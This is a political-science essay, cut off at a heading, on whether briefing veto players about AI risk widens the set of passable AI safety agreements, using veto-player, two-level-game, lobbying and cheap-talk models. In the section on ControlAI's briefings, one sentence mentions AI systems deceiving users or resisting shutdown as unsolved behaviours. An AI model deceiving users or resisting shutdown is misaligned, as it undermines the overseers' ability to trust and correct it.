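# Does giving technical information to domestic veto players make AI safety agreements more likely?

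## Who can block an AI safety agreement, and what they could be told

An AI safety agreement is a set of binding rules for reducing the risk that advanced AI systems cause serious harm. It can be a domestic law, such as one requiring companies to test systems for dangerous abilities before release, or a promise among several states to impose such rules at home. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a handful of companies build. The rules need the consent of legislators, presidents, ministers and leaders of coalition parties, few of whom are AI specialists. If one of them refuses, the existing rules can stay in place.

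People disagree about whether better technical information would make domestic veto players less likely to refuse an AI safety agreement. One view is that they hold out because they do not know what AI systems can do or how they fail, and that evidence would persuade many of them. Another is that they follow their interests (re-election, revenue, national advantage) and discount conflicting evidence. A more pessimistic possibility is that information hardens opposition, for example by showing a government how much it would give up under a treaty. Testing any of these claims requires first settling whose consent counts and how much their views would have to change to affect the outcome.

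### Veto players and the win set

The standard vocabulary comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis, whose *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before a policy can change. A collective actor, such as a chamber of parliament, agrees by majority vote. The status quo is the policy that stays in force if the players agree on nothing. The win set is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo, and therefore the changes that could pass. Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) tied the size of the win set to the number of players, the distance between their preferences and the internal unity of each one. When there are many players who are far apart and internally united, the win set is small and no large departure from the status quo is possible, whatever its merits.

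Institutional veto players get their veto from a constitution. In the United States they are the president, the House and the Senate. An upper house that can only delay a bill, as in Britain, does not count. Partisan veto players are the parties in a governing coalition. Constitutions do not name them, and a coalition can sometimes pass a law without a small partner's consent, but a partner that loses a serious dispute can resign and bring the government down. Tsebelis quotes a leader of the Danish liberal party on being in such a coalition: "We could stop everything we did not like." He also counts two institutional players with the same political make-up as one, which he calls the absorption rule. Under that rule, the presidency, House and Senate counted as one player on at least some issues after the 1992 election, so the number of veto players in Washington can change at any election,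 including the one in November 2026.

Tsebelis accepted that some players with no formal veto can still act as veto players, including armies, well-placed individuals, and powerful interest groups in their own policy areas. His example is the chair of the Senate armed services committee, who obstructed a nomination by President George H. W. Bush and later President Clinton's policy on gay people in the military. Tsebelis left such players out of his comparisons between countries, on the assumption that their effects cancel out over many issues and years, but he added that a case study has to identify all of them. This applies to AI safety, where defence and intelligence agencies may object to limits on systems they want to use, and firms can often stop a change without holding a vote. Firms are veto players only in this informal sense, because they must usually win over somebody who holds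 a vote, whereas a senate can block an agreement by itself.

In a simple example, the strictness of AI law runs from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a ban on frontier development), and the status quo is 1. Three veto players have ideal points at 3, 6 and 8, and each judges a proposal only by its distance from that ideal. The first player's ideal is 2 away from the status quo, so this player accepts anything less than 2 away from 3, or between 1 and 5. In general, a player with ideal *i*, facing a less strict status quo *s*, accepts everything between *s* and 2*i* − *s*. The upper limits for the second and third players are therefore 11 and 15, both off the scale. All three must agree, so only policies between 1 and 5 pass.

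| Case | Ideal points | Upper limits | What can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 3, 6, 8 | 5, 11, 15 | between 1 and 5 |
| First player moves up to 4 | 4, 6, 8 | 7, 11, 15 | between 1 and 7 |
| Third player moves up to 10 | 3, 6, 10 | 5, 11, 19 | between 1 and 5 |
| First player moves down to 2 | 2, 6, 8 | 3, 11, 15 | between 1 and 3 |

Information widens the win set only if it reaches the most resistant player. A briefing that moves that player up by one point extends the limit by two, but if it makes the player warier of rules, the win set shrinks at the same rate. Moving the keenest player all the way to 10 doesn't change the limit.

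Which policy is chosen from the win set depends a good deal on who makes the proposal. Tsebelis calls this player the agenda setter and expects it to pick the policy it likes best from those the others would accept. In the starting position, a proposer at 8 gets a rule just short of 5, and a proposer at 3 gets 3. Evidence that moves the player at 6 to 7 does not change the outcome in this position. Once the first player has moved to 4 and the limit is 7, the same evidence can matter, because the player it moves would, as proposer, ask for nearly 7 instead of 6. Convincing sympathetic players can therefore help, but only after the resistant one has moved.

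A player's limit depends on the status quo, *s*, as well as the player's ideal point. If AI systems grow more capable while the law stays the same, the existing rule may come to protect people as little as a rule at 0 once did. Setting *s* to 0 raises the first player's limit from 5 to 6, although that player's ideal point has not changed. Evidence of rising capability could therefore widen the win set without changing anyone's view of how strict the law should be.

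Many veto players are chambers, where one member's view matters far more than most. If 100 senators are ranked from most to least willing to accept a strict rule, the 51st decides under a simple majority and the 67th decides if two thirds are needed, so persuading the 20th doesn't change the outcome. Proposals also differ on issues other than strictness, such as who enforces the rule and who pays for damage. With several issues in play, a divided chamber can accept a slightly wider range of policies than a single person can. An individual accepts only policies closer to their ideal than the status quo is, and Tsebelis calls the distance between the ideal and the status quo *d*. For a chamber under majority rule, he puts the outer bound at *d* + 2*r* from its political centre, where *r* is the radius of the smallest circle that touches every line with no majority on either side, and is usually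 small.

### Two tables at once

An international agreement must satisfy veto players in every country that signs, whereas a domestic statute must satisfy those in only one. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described such talks as a two-level game in which negotiators bargain with each other (Level I) and each must then win consent at home (Level II). Ratification usually means the domestic approval that makes an agreement binding on a state, but Putnam used the word for any domestic decision on which carrying out the deal depends. If trade unions withhold the cooperation that an austerity programme needs, ratification has failed in his sense, and an AI inspection scheme could fail the same way if companies refused to admit inspectors. Since both sides must approve an identical text, domestic players can only accept or reject the agreement as it stands, unless the talks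 are reopened.

Agreement is possible only where the countries' win sets overlap. The veto players of the country in the table accept rules between 1 and 5. If a partner country already has a rule at 4 and its most resistant player has an ideal of 6, then by the same arithmetic its veto players accept rules between 4 and 8, and a common rule has to lie between 4 and 5. If evidence moves the ideal of the first country's most resistant player from 3 to 4, the range for a common rule widens to between 4 and 7. If that ideal moves to 2 instead, the first country accepts nothing above 3 and no agreement is possible.

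However, a wider win set lets a government's partners push harder for concessions, because the government could get more approved at home, so a negotiator with less room to compromise may get a better deal. During the Panama Canal talks, President Carter warned the Panamanian leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would endanger Senate consent. A government therefore has mixed motives about preparing its legislature for a compromise. Putnam observed that winning over domestic players in advance can undermine a negotiator's attempt to appear firm abroad.

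In Putnam's account, technical information can affect an agreement in two ways. First, it can change how bad domestic players think having no agreement would be. The worse they think it would be, the larger the win set, and evidence of danger bears directly on that judgment. Second, it can affect whether governments trust each other to keep their promises. A government can break its word because it chooses to cheat or because its legislature won't approve what it promised. Putnam calls the latter involuntary defection and argues that fear of it can be just as fatal to cooperation. Foreign governments therefore have reason to care what American senators believe, and governments do lobby each other's domestic players.

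Putnam's main case also shows that governments can reach an agreement largely without persuasion. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, Germany promised extra public spending, Japan promised faster growth, and the United States promised to lift price controls on domestic oil. Some people did change their minds. One reluctant German convert explained that even the cautious Bank for International Settlements had eventually backed coordinated stimulus. But Putnam concluded that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. He also showed that an international bargain can offer something that domestic politics cannot. A legislator who opposes lifting oil price controls may accept it in return for export jobs that depend on growth abroad. Because legislators can change their votes this way without changing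 their opinions, a signed agreement is weak evidence that anyone has learned anything.

### What ratification requires

American law offers several routes to an international commitment, and each has its own veto players. The Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present and voting to approve a treaty, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains what can happen before that vote. The Foreign Relations Committee can send the treaty to the floor with a favourable report, an unfavourable one or no recommendation, or it can decline to act. If it does not act, the treaty stays before the committee from one Congress to the next, without a vote or a return to the president. On the floor, a simple majority can change the text or attach reservations, and the foreign partners must approve any changed text again.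 Hathaway (2008), in the *Yale Law Journal*, gave the example of the Law of the Sea Convention, which reached the Senate in 1994. A small but determined opposition had kept it from receiving consent for over a decade.

Most American international commitments are not submitted to the Senate as treaties. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, defines an executive agreement as a binding international agreement that the president makes without the Senate's advice and consent. Some rest on authority that the president already has. Others, known as congressional-executive agreements, pass through both houses like ordinary bills. Presidents also sign non-binding instruments, which create no legal duty but may carry political weight. Even when an agreement does not need the Senate's consent as a treaty, Congress may still have to act, because many agreements contain provisions that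 American courts cannot enforce until Congress passes a statute to implement them. For example, a president might promise other governments that American developers will admit inspectors, but still need Congress to pass a law requiring developers to do so.

An ordinary statute needs a majority in the House and the Senate and the president's signature, or two thirds of both houses to override a veto. Senate opponents can usually also force a vote on ending debate, which takes 60 senators. Compared with a treaty, a statute therefore adds the House as a veto player but requires the support of only the 60th most willing senator, rather than the 67th. Whose beliefs matter depends on the agreement's legal form, so briefings planned for one form may reach the wrong people for another.

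In the United Kingdom, the government negotiates and ratifies treaties. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, it must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days. The House of Commons can delay ratification repeatedly by voting against it, but the House of Lords cannot. Changes to domestic law need an Act of Parliament. Tsebelis counts Britain as having a single veto player because one party usually controls both the government and the Commons.

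The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally proposes EU laws, which then need approval from the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit. The Council usually decides by a qualified majority, now 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The Council needs the Parliament's consent for most international agreements in areas where the Parliament shares lawmaking power. If an agreement also covers powers that the member states have kept, each state ratifies it separately, which can add more than two dozen sets of veto players.

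Formally, China's State Council concludes treaties and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. The Communist Party leadership directs both, so its consent is the one that matters. Putnam's framework covers such cases because it does not require ratification to be democratic. He gives the example of Japan in 1930, where the prevailing interpretation of the constitution gave the military a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty.

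### What the players could be told

Technical information here means evidence about what AI systems can do, how they fail, what harm is likely, whether a rule would work, and whether inspectors could check compliance. These kinds of evidence address different doubts.

In a capability test, an evaluator gives a system a set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and records how many it completes. The result is often a lower bound, since the system may complete more with better tools or instructions. Incident reports describe what a system did wrong in use or in development, which safeguard failed, and who was harmed. They are easier for non-specialists to understand than test scores, but a single incident gives little idea of how often such failures happen, and the company involved may hold most of the records. Both kinds of information bear on the danger of keeping the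 status quo.

Risk estimates give a probability for harm that has not yet occurred, and they can be too uncertain to guide a decision. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $1 billion a year, while a 1 in 100 chance is an expected loss of $10 billion. If experts disagree by that much, a legislator can cite a credible estimate to support either of two very different laws.

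Figures on compliance costs cover the staff a rule would require and the delay and lost revenue it would cause. They can make a veto player more or less willing to accept an agreement. Learning that mandatory testing would take a thousandth of a developer's budget removes a reason to refuse for someone who feared it would take a tenth, but adds one for someone who had assumed it was free. The developers usually know these figures best, which is awkward because they would also pay the costs.

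Verification methods, such as inspections of data centres, records of where advanced chips go, and tests by outside evaluators, are used to check whether others comply with an agreement. They matter most for treaties. A senator may accept that the danger is real and still vote no because they expect a rival state to sign and then cheat. More evidence about the danger would not answer that objection, but a credible method of inspection might. Inspection would not help much with involuntary defection, where the partner government may be sincere but its parliament might not ratify the agreement.

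The most resistant player in the worked example could be at 3 for any of these reasons, and a capability test would not sway someone whose real worry is cost. The player could also be at 3 because of donors, voters or a place in the party leadership, and then none of the five kinds of information would have much effect.

### From exposure to agreement

Evidence leads to an agreement through five steps: exposure, belief, stated position, vote and agreement. Exposure means that the veto player, or an adviser the player relies on, receives the information and pays attention to it. Belief is a change in what the player thinks is true about AI systems, the harm they may do or the proposed rule. The stated position is what the player then says in public. For legislators, a convenient measure of this is cosponsorship, which is formal public support for a bill before any vote. The vote stands for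 any act of formal consent, including a president's signature. Agreement follows only when every veto player has consented, including those in each country concerned if the agreement is international.

Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. A legislator can read a briefing and disbelieve it, believe it and say nothing, or cosponsor a bill that never leaves committee. The losses also compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the lawmakers who receive a briefing understand it, half of those change a belief, half of those change their public position, and half of those go on to vote differently. Only one in sixteen of the briefed lawmakers then changes their vote, and the law changes only if those lawmakers include the pivotal votes.

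The later steps are also the hardest to observe. Putnam pointed out that negotiators who expect a rejection at home may abandon the talks before any vote takes place. A legislature can therefore block an AI treaty without seeing its text. Evidence can help a treaty just as invisibly, by giving a government reason to think its legislature would approve it.

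## The view that veto players lack information and would accept rules if they had it

On this view, a legislator who opposes an AI safety rule has usually made a reasonable choice on poor evidence. Suppose legislators compare the harm a rule would prevent with what it would cost, and accept the rule if

*p* × *H* × *a* > *c*

where *p* is the probability of the harm without the rule, *H* is its size, *a* is the share of it that the rule would avert, and *c* is the rule's cost. Take a harm of 1,000 and a cost of 10, both in billions of dollars, and a rule that averts 30 per cent of the harm. A legislator who puts the probability at 2 per cent expects the rule to save 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.3 = 6, which is less than it costs, and rejects it. At 5 per cent the rule saves 15, and the same legislator accepts it without any change in values.

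The threshold probability is the cost divided by *H* × *a*, which here is 10/300, or about 3.3 per cent. Evidence about the probability changes the decision only if it moves the legislator's estimate across that threshold. A rise from 3 to 4 per cent would change the decision, but a rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent would not. A legislator whose estimate stays at 2 per cent would accept the rule on learning that it averts more than half of the harm, or that it costs less than 6.

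The view also depends on the evidence showing a risk high enough to justify the rule. If the true probability is 1 per cent, a well-informed legislator will reject this rule, and one who supported it after guessing 5 per cent will withdraw that support on learning the true figure. People who hold the view about AI believe the danger is well above the level that would justify rules, and that most lawmakers who underrate it have never looked into it.

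### Why legislators would want expert help

In a series of formal models of Congress published from 1987 onwards, Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel made an influential argument that legislators value expertise. In these models, legislators vote on the text of a law but care about its results, which they can't predict exactly.

Suppose a chamber wants an outcome of 5 on some scale and knows that any law will produce a result 2 points above or below its text, with equal chances. Without more information, it writes 5 and gets 3 or 7. A committee that has studied the subject knows the direction of the error, so it can write 3 or 7 and get 5. Even if the committee prefers 6 and writes its bills to get it, the chamber ends up 1 point from its target instead of 2.

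A chamber therefore has a reason to reward members who study a subject, even members it disagrees with. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, it can do so by limiting its own right to amend a committee's bill, which lets the committee get more of what it wants and makes expertise worth acquiring. But the further the committee's aims are from the chamber's, the less the chamber can learn from the committee's bill.

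This supports part of the information view, since legislators who are unsure how an AI law would turn out should welcome evidence. However, learning more doesn't change the outcome that legislators in the model want. Expertise helps them reach that outcome, and whether this requires a stricter law depends on what the expert finds.

Legislators may want evidence but have no time to use it. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) try to explain why American lobbyists mostly lobby legislators who already agree with them, which would be strange if the aim were persuasion. They argue that lobbyists do work for these legislators. A legislator cares about many issues and has a small staff, so progress on one issue comes at the expense of another. A lobbyist who specialises in one issue can provide analysis, draft amendments and a count of likely votes. Hall and Deardorff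 cite a senator who said that lobbyists could tell him "in thirty minutes or less what it would take me hours to learn".

Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a grant. Suppose an office has 100 hours a month and spends 10 of them on AI. If a lobbyist saves the office 10 hours by writing a speech the legislator was going to give anyway, the office might spend one of those hours on AI and nine on other work. Usually, though, a lobbyist needs the office's involvement, because only a legislator can offer an amendment or call in favours from colleagues. The help then works like a matching grant, which the office receives only if it puts in hours of its own. If each staff hour spent on AI brings two hours of a lobbyist's work, AI becomes a much better use of staff time, and the office may well drop something else to work on it.

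On this account, information makes existing supporters work harder but doesn't change anyone's opinion. Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will ignore their opponents, who have no use for help with a bill they oppose, and will seldom approach undecided legislators. In the earlier example of three veto players, lobbyists would help the players at 6 and 8 but not the resistant player at 3. An ally who receives this help may cosponsor a bill and push for a hearing on it without winning it any votes.

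Hall and Deardorff do expect lobbyists to try persuasion when a legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt, but they think these conditions seldom hold together. AI is a new subject on which many legislators have made no commitments, so the first condition may often hold. A bill stuck in committee does not meet the other two. Undecided legislators can still get the information from colleagues, because lobbyists tell their allies in the legislature who is wavering and why, and those allies try to persuade them.

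### Governments that do not know what they want

Gilligan and Krehbiel, like Hall and Deardorff in their basic model, assume that legislators know what they want. The political scientist Peter Haas studied cases in which governments may not. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on experts and international policy, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project to which they apply their knowledge. Members of an interest group can want the same policy without agreeing on what causes the problem. Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if findings undermine their causal beliefs, whereas he expects an interest group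 to carry on.

In Haas's account, experts gain influence when leaders are uncertain. Leaders facing an unfamiliar technical problem often can't tell which policy would serve them, and a crisis can disrupt the routines they would otherwise fall back on. They turn to experts, who explain what causes what, describe each option's side effects and rule some options out. Their advice can change a government's idea of its own interests. Some experts take posts in ministries and international bodies, which helps their influence outlast the crisis. If one network of experts advises several governments, those governments' policies are more likely to converge, which would make an AI treaty easier to reach.

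Haas had earlier studied the Mediterranean Action Plan, a joint effort to protect the sea from pollution. In *Do regimes matter?* (1989), he argued that the plan gave power to a group of experts, who then redirected their governments towards new objectives. The experts worked together across borders and helped align national policies. The case is a good example of experts changing governments' aims, but they gained their power through a plan that already existed, so it is better evidence about why states comply with an agreement than about why they consent to one.

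Adler (1992) described how the American government based its negotiations with the Soviet Union on the ideas of arms control experts. The arrangements around the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against incoming missiles, grew out of these ideas. The case for such a treaty is that a shield against missiles can frighten a rival into building more missiles to get through it. This isn't obvious to a newcomer, because a shield sounds harmless. A leader who had never met the argument could reject the treaty out of misunderstanding, and people who hold the information view hope to correct this sort of mistake.

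Adler also found that the arms control community was several factions with some common ground and shared rivals. AI researchers disagree about how likely advanced systems are to cause a catastrophe and how it would happen, so they may not meet Haas's definition, which requires shared causal beliefs. If Adler is right, they could still influence governments, as long as they agree on enough to recommend the same measures.

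Critics of this literature suspect that experts gain influence only where governments already want to act. They argue that leaders choose advisers who will justify a decision already made, which makes the advisers look powerful afterwards. Haas describes this objection himself, and accepts that some leaders want advice only to legitimise a policy or to have someone to blame if it fails. But he argues that a leader in a crisis may not know which policy is in their own political interest, and then has no settled aim for the advice to serve. Leaders may also let experts keep the authority they were given in a crisis after it ends. Even experts brought in for show sometimes steer policy towards goals the leaders did not have in mind.

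Haas's reply is most convincing for new problems, before parties and firms have worked out what they stand to gain or lose. He concedes that politics tends to settle the issue when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into camps, and that research on science advice in American policy had found at best slight and passing effects. John Ikenberry's study of postwar economic planning, in the same journal issue, found that experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. AI safety was arguably such a matter a few years ago, but it is much harder to call it one now that governments and companies argue about it in public.

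The kind of evidence available for Haas's theory also makes its critics hard to refute. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the idea had developed little since 1992 and that most of the research focused on groups of scientists and used single case studies. One success, such as the Mediterranean plan or the ozone agreement, can't show what a government would have done without its experts. To learn that, researchers would have to compare it with governments that faced the same problem without such a community to advise them. Haas and his colleagues set out to make such comparisons, but governments that listen to experts may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how much they already wanted to act.

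### Unaware lawmakers and the risk of speaking first

In AI policy, the people who argue most directly that lawmakers lack information are campaigners who brief them. One is Leticia García Martínez, who leads work with British parliamentarians at ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Her *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes lawmakers who have too little time to study the subject. Their offices often have only two to five staff, who deal with constituents' problems and everything that passes through Parliament. They won't seek out long technical papers and then work out what the terms mean. Many of the parliamentarians she met were surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist being shut down, and that experts don't know how to prevent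 such behaviour.

She quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who found similar gaps in knowledge in Congress. In December 2024, people in at least five congressional offices, some of them connected with the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. Two months later, a member of the House of Representatives did not know that people can't, by default, understand the inner workings of large language models. In April 2025, the director of a district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is. Mass_Driver concludes that most politicians will never understand the danger unless somebody goes to Washington to explain it in person.

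Campaigners choose which stories to tell, and these support their case for more campaigning. Busy offices may well have lacked these facts, but the stories can't show that this was the obstacle. A legislator can learn that whistleblower laws leave out AI developers and still oppose extending them. García Martínez herself recalls a parliamentarian who interrupted a briefing to ask what they could do about the problem, since they could go home fully aware of it and still not know. A briefing on danger alone raises *p* in the decision rule, but the legislator still needs a proposal to apply the rule to.

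Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Across the two waves, 52 per cent felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI and 30 per cent felt adequately informed. On some questions many answered "don't know", including 26 per cent when asked how AI would affect international conflicts.

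OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves, and public attention to AI rose sharply. The share of officials who thought the government should regulate AI went from 56 to 74 per cent. Support rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. This suggests that many officials did not hold fixed positions, which gives the information view some support. But nobody randomly assigned officials to learn about AI, and Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences over the same period. Officials may have been following voters, who were also worrying about AI.

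Another of the survey's results is harder to reconcile with the idea that lawmakers mainly need to hear about the danger. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats consistently supported regulation more. The two parties seem to hold roughly the same *p* and *H* but reach different conclusions, so they must disagree about whether rules work, what rules cost, or something the decision rule leaves out, such as how large a role government should have. More evidence of danger wouldn't close that gap, although evidence about *a* or *c* might narrow it.

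The survey also ended in mid-2023, and the local officials it questioned have no vote on federal laws or treaties. Members of Congress have more staff, and by 2026 they had heard far more about AI than a township official had in 2023.

A lawmaker who knows the facts may still keep quiet about them, which advocates attribute to worry about how colleagues would react. In the strict sense, a fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Private briefings don't produce common knowledge, so every member of a chamber could leave one worried about AI while assuming that the others would think them foolish for bringing it up.

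García Martínez uses the term more loosely, to describe a problem that enough people know about that awareness spreads by itself. But ControlAI's method also fits the stricter meaning. It asks the parliamentarians it briefs to support a public statement, so that their colleagues can see they understand the issue and care about it. She says the first supporters were the hardest to win because taking a position seemed riskiest to them. Later supporters could point to colleagues who had already done so, and existing supporters began to introduce new ones.

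Public support for a rule can depend heavily on the first few legislators to speak. Suppose ten legislators privately favour a rule. The first will say so alone, the second will speak after one colleague has, the third after two, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. If the second legislator were slightly more cautious and also waited for two colleagues, only the first would speak. An observer would conclude that the chamber has almost no interest in the rule, although all ten still favour it. If a briefing then gave the second legislator enough confidence to speak after one colleague, the other eight would follow.

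If chambers work this way, briefings could look useless for months and then seem to succeed all at once, and the number of people briefed would be a poor guide to their effect. A campaign could also win support without changing anyone's estimate of the danger, by changing only what legislators believe about each other. The same mechanism could just as easily work against a rule if the first legislators to speak up oppose it. A legislator's public support also doesn't always show that they learned something. García Martínez notes that growing numbers of constituents were using ControlAI's email tool to contact their MPs during the same campaign, so some MPs may have signed to satisfy voters.

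### What should happen if the view is right

If missing information is the main obstacle, veto players who receive good evidence that the danger is above the tipping point should become more willing to accept rules than similar players who don't. The comparison is essential because support can also rise for other reasons. An advocate who briefed a group of American local officials between the 2022 and 2023 surveys would probably have seen their support for regulation rise, and could easily have taken credit for a general trend.

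The least informed veto players should also change their estimates the most when they receive new information. Suppose two legislators both put the probability of harm at 2 per cent, one on a hunch and the other after long study. The first gives that estimate the weight of 50 past episodes, one of them harmful, and the second gives it the weight of 500, ten of them harmful. Both then learn of 50 new episodes, five of them harmful. The first legislator's estimate rises to 6 per cent (6 in 100) and the second's to about 2.7 per cent (15 in 550). If the tipping point for accepting rules is 3.3 per cent, the first legislator now accepts them and the second still opposes them.

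In Hall and Deardorff's theory, by contrast, information is mainly a subsidy, so the strongest supporters should respond most, by working harder on the issue, and opponents should hardly respond at all. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by recording legislators' knowledge and positions before a briefing, then checking whether it changed their opinions or only how much they worked on the issue.

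Finally, the effects should spread to colleagues who received no briefing. If briefed legislators talk to the others, both groups' views change, and comparing the two groups understates the effect of the briefings. Researchers could instead compare unbriefed legislators who work closely with a briefed colleague, for instance on a committee, with unbriefed legislators who don't. If the common knowledge argument is correct, the first group should become more willing to support rules in public, especially after the briefed colleague has spoken out.

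## The view that interests decide and information is discounted

A legislator can accept every fact in a briefing on AI and still vote against a safety rule, because supporting it could cost them their seat or their standing in the party. The decision rule in the information view compared only the expected public benefit of a rule, *p* × *H* × *a*, with its public cost, *c*. Legislators who also count the damage to themselves accept the rule only if

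*p* × *H* × *a* > *c* + *k*

where *k* is the amount of public benefit they would give up to avoid that damage. In the earlier example, the rule cost 10 and could avert harm of 300, so the threshold probability was 3.3 per cent. If *k* is 8, the threshold rises to 6 per cent (18/300), and evidence that moves a legislator's estimate from 2 to 5 per cent no longer changes the vote. If *k* is above 290, even certainty that the harm is coming won't change it. The political cost can also be negative, because voters may demand action, and a legislator may then support a rule without believing that it is needed.

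People who hold this view also doubt that briefings change legislators' estimates much. Legislators know that most of the evidence they receive comes from people who want something from them, so even a perfectly rational legislator would have good reason to discount much of it. Experiments with politicians have also found that some interpret evidence to fit what they already believe.

### How much a biased adviser can convey

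Cheap talk means claims that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information it can convey when an informed adviser and an uninformed decision-maker want different things.

In a simple version from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the risk lies between 0 and 1, and a legislator without advice thinks every value equally likely. The legislator wants the strictness of the rule to equal the risk. The adviser knows the true risk, *t*, but wants a rule of strictness *t* + *b*. The legislator knows the adviser's bias, *b*. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one they wanted.

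An adviser with a bias of 0.1 has a reason to misreport the risk. If the risk is 0.5, the adviser wants a rule of 0.6, and would report 0.6 to a legislator who took reports at face value. A legislator who expected this would subtract 0.1, the adviser would then add more, and soon the legislator could learn nothing from the exact figures.

The adviser can stay honest by sending a vaguer message. Suppose the adviser says only whether the risk is below or above 0.3. The legislator then picks the middle of the stated range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". An adviser who sees a risk of exactly 0.3 wants a rule of 0.4, halfway between those two, and so is indifferent between the messages. An adviser who sees a lower risk prefers the rule at 0.15, and one who sees a higher risk prefers the rule at 0.65, so the adviser never gains by lying. In general, the dividing point is 1/2 −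 2*b*.

Finer messages don't work at this bias. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) derives a condition that makes each range wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1, three ranges would need a total width of more than 1.2, but the scale is only 1 wide. With a bias of 0.25, a second range would have to fill the whole scale, leaving no room for the first.

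| Adviser's bias | The most the adviser can convey | Cut in the legislator's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | below or above 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | below or above 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | nothing | 0% |

These figures are upper limits, because a legislator can always ignore the adviser. An adviser who is ignored has no reason to choose words carefully, so ignoring them remains sensible. But a moderately biased adviser can still be very useful. In the table, at a bias of 0.1, one crude message removes most of the legislator's expected error.

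Advocates known for wanting strict rules have the most trouble convincing legislators that risk is high. With a bias of 0.2, a message of "high risk" covers everything from 0.1 to 1, and the legislator responds with a rule of 0.55, barely above the 0.5 they would have chosen without advice. Even an honest advocate can't convey that the real risk is 0.9. A message of "low risk" would have far more effect, lowering the rule to 0.05. Across all levels of risk, the advocate's bias doesn't make rules stricter on average, since the mean is still 0.5. It only makes them fit the risk less well, which hurts both the advocate and the legislator.

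By contrast, a firm that wants slightly looser rules than the legislator (a bias of 0.1) can convey whether the risk is below or above 0.7, so its warnings are more precise than its reassurances. A firm that wants no rules at any level of risk can convey nothing about the risk by cheap talk, because it would always call its systems safe. The MIT lecturer compares this to job applicants telling an employer that they are good workers. An advocate who would want a ban at any level of risk cannot convey anything about the risk by cheap talk either.

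Bias in this model is the distance between what the speaker and the listener want, so the same advocate can inform one legislator but not another. Information passes most easily to people who already nearly agree with the speaker. This is a problem for anyone trying to widen the win set, because the win set depends on the most resistant veto player.

### Ratification on the word of an interested party

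A legislature often knows less about a treaty than the executive that negotiated it. Milner and Rosendorff (1996), in *Trade Negotiations, Information and Domestic Politics*, modelled ratification by a Congress that has incomplete information but can learn from interest groups. In their model, cooperation is more likely when these groups inform Congress, especially where there would otherwise have been no agreement. The group's signal is an endorsement, a public judgment from a better informed party that a less informed decision-maker uses as a shortcut.

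A simple example shows why the endorser's interests matter. Suppose the most resistant player in the earlier example, who preferred anything between 1 and 5 to the status quo, is a legislature. It can't tell how strict a treaty would be in practice, and thinks every value from 0 to 10 is equally likely. On average, the treaty would be 2.9 away from the legislature's ideal of 3, while the status quo is only 2 away, so the legislature rejects the treaty. Now suppose an informed group endorses any treaty that the group itself prefers to the status quo.

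| Group's ideal point | Treaties the group endorses | Legislature's response to an endorsement | Mistakes the legislature makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | between 1 and 4 | approves | rejects treaties between 4 and 5 that it would have liked |
| 3 | between 1 and 5 | approves | none |
| 4 | between 1 and 7 | approves | approves treaties between 5 and 7 that it would have disliked |
| 8 | everything above 1 | rejects | rejects treaties between 1 and 5 that it would have liked |

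Without the endorsement, the legislature rejects the treaty in every case. Groups close to the legislature make agreement possible, as Milner and Rosendorff found, but which treaties pass depends on what the group will accept. The group at 8 has no influence because it would endorse almost anything. A campaign group that supports every proposal to restrict AI could lack influence for the same reason.

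If legislators rely on AI companies or defence agencies to judge an AI treaty, their judgment may be only as good as the guidance they get. A company with an ideal of 1 or less would never endorse a rule stricter than the status quo, so legislators could not learn from its opposition whether a strict treaty was good.

Milner and Rosendorff also found that cooperation becomes less likely as government becomes more divided, and that internal divisions weaken a state's leverage abroad. This conflicts with Putnam's argument that a negotiator with little room to compromise may get a better deal. In *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (1997), they found that Putnam's argument holds only under certain conditions, and that elections affect both the chance of ratification and the terms of the agreement. They studied trade, where interest groups have long experience of judging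 how a deal would affect them. Few groups could yet judge how an AI treaty would affect them.

### Persuading a majority

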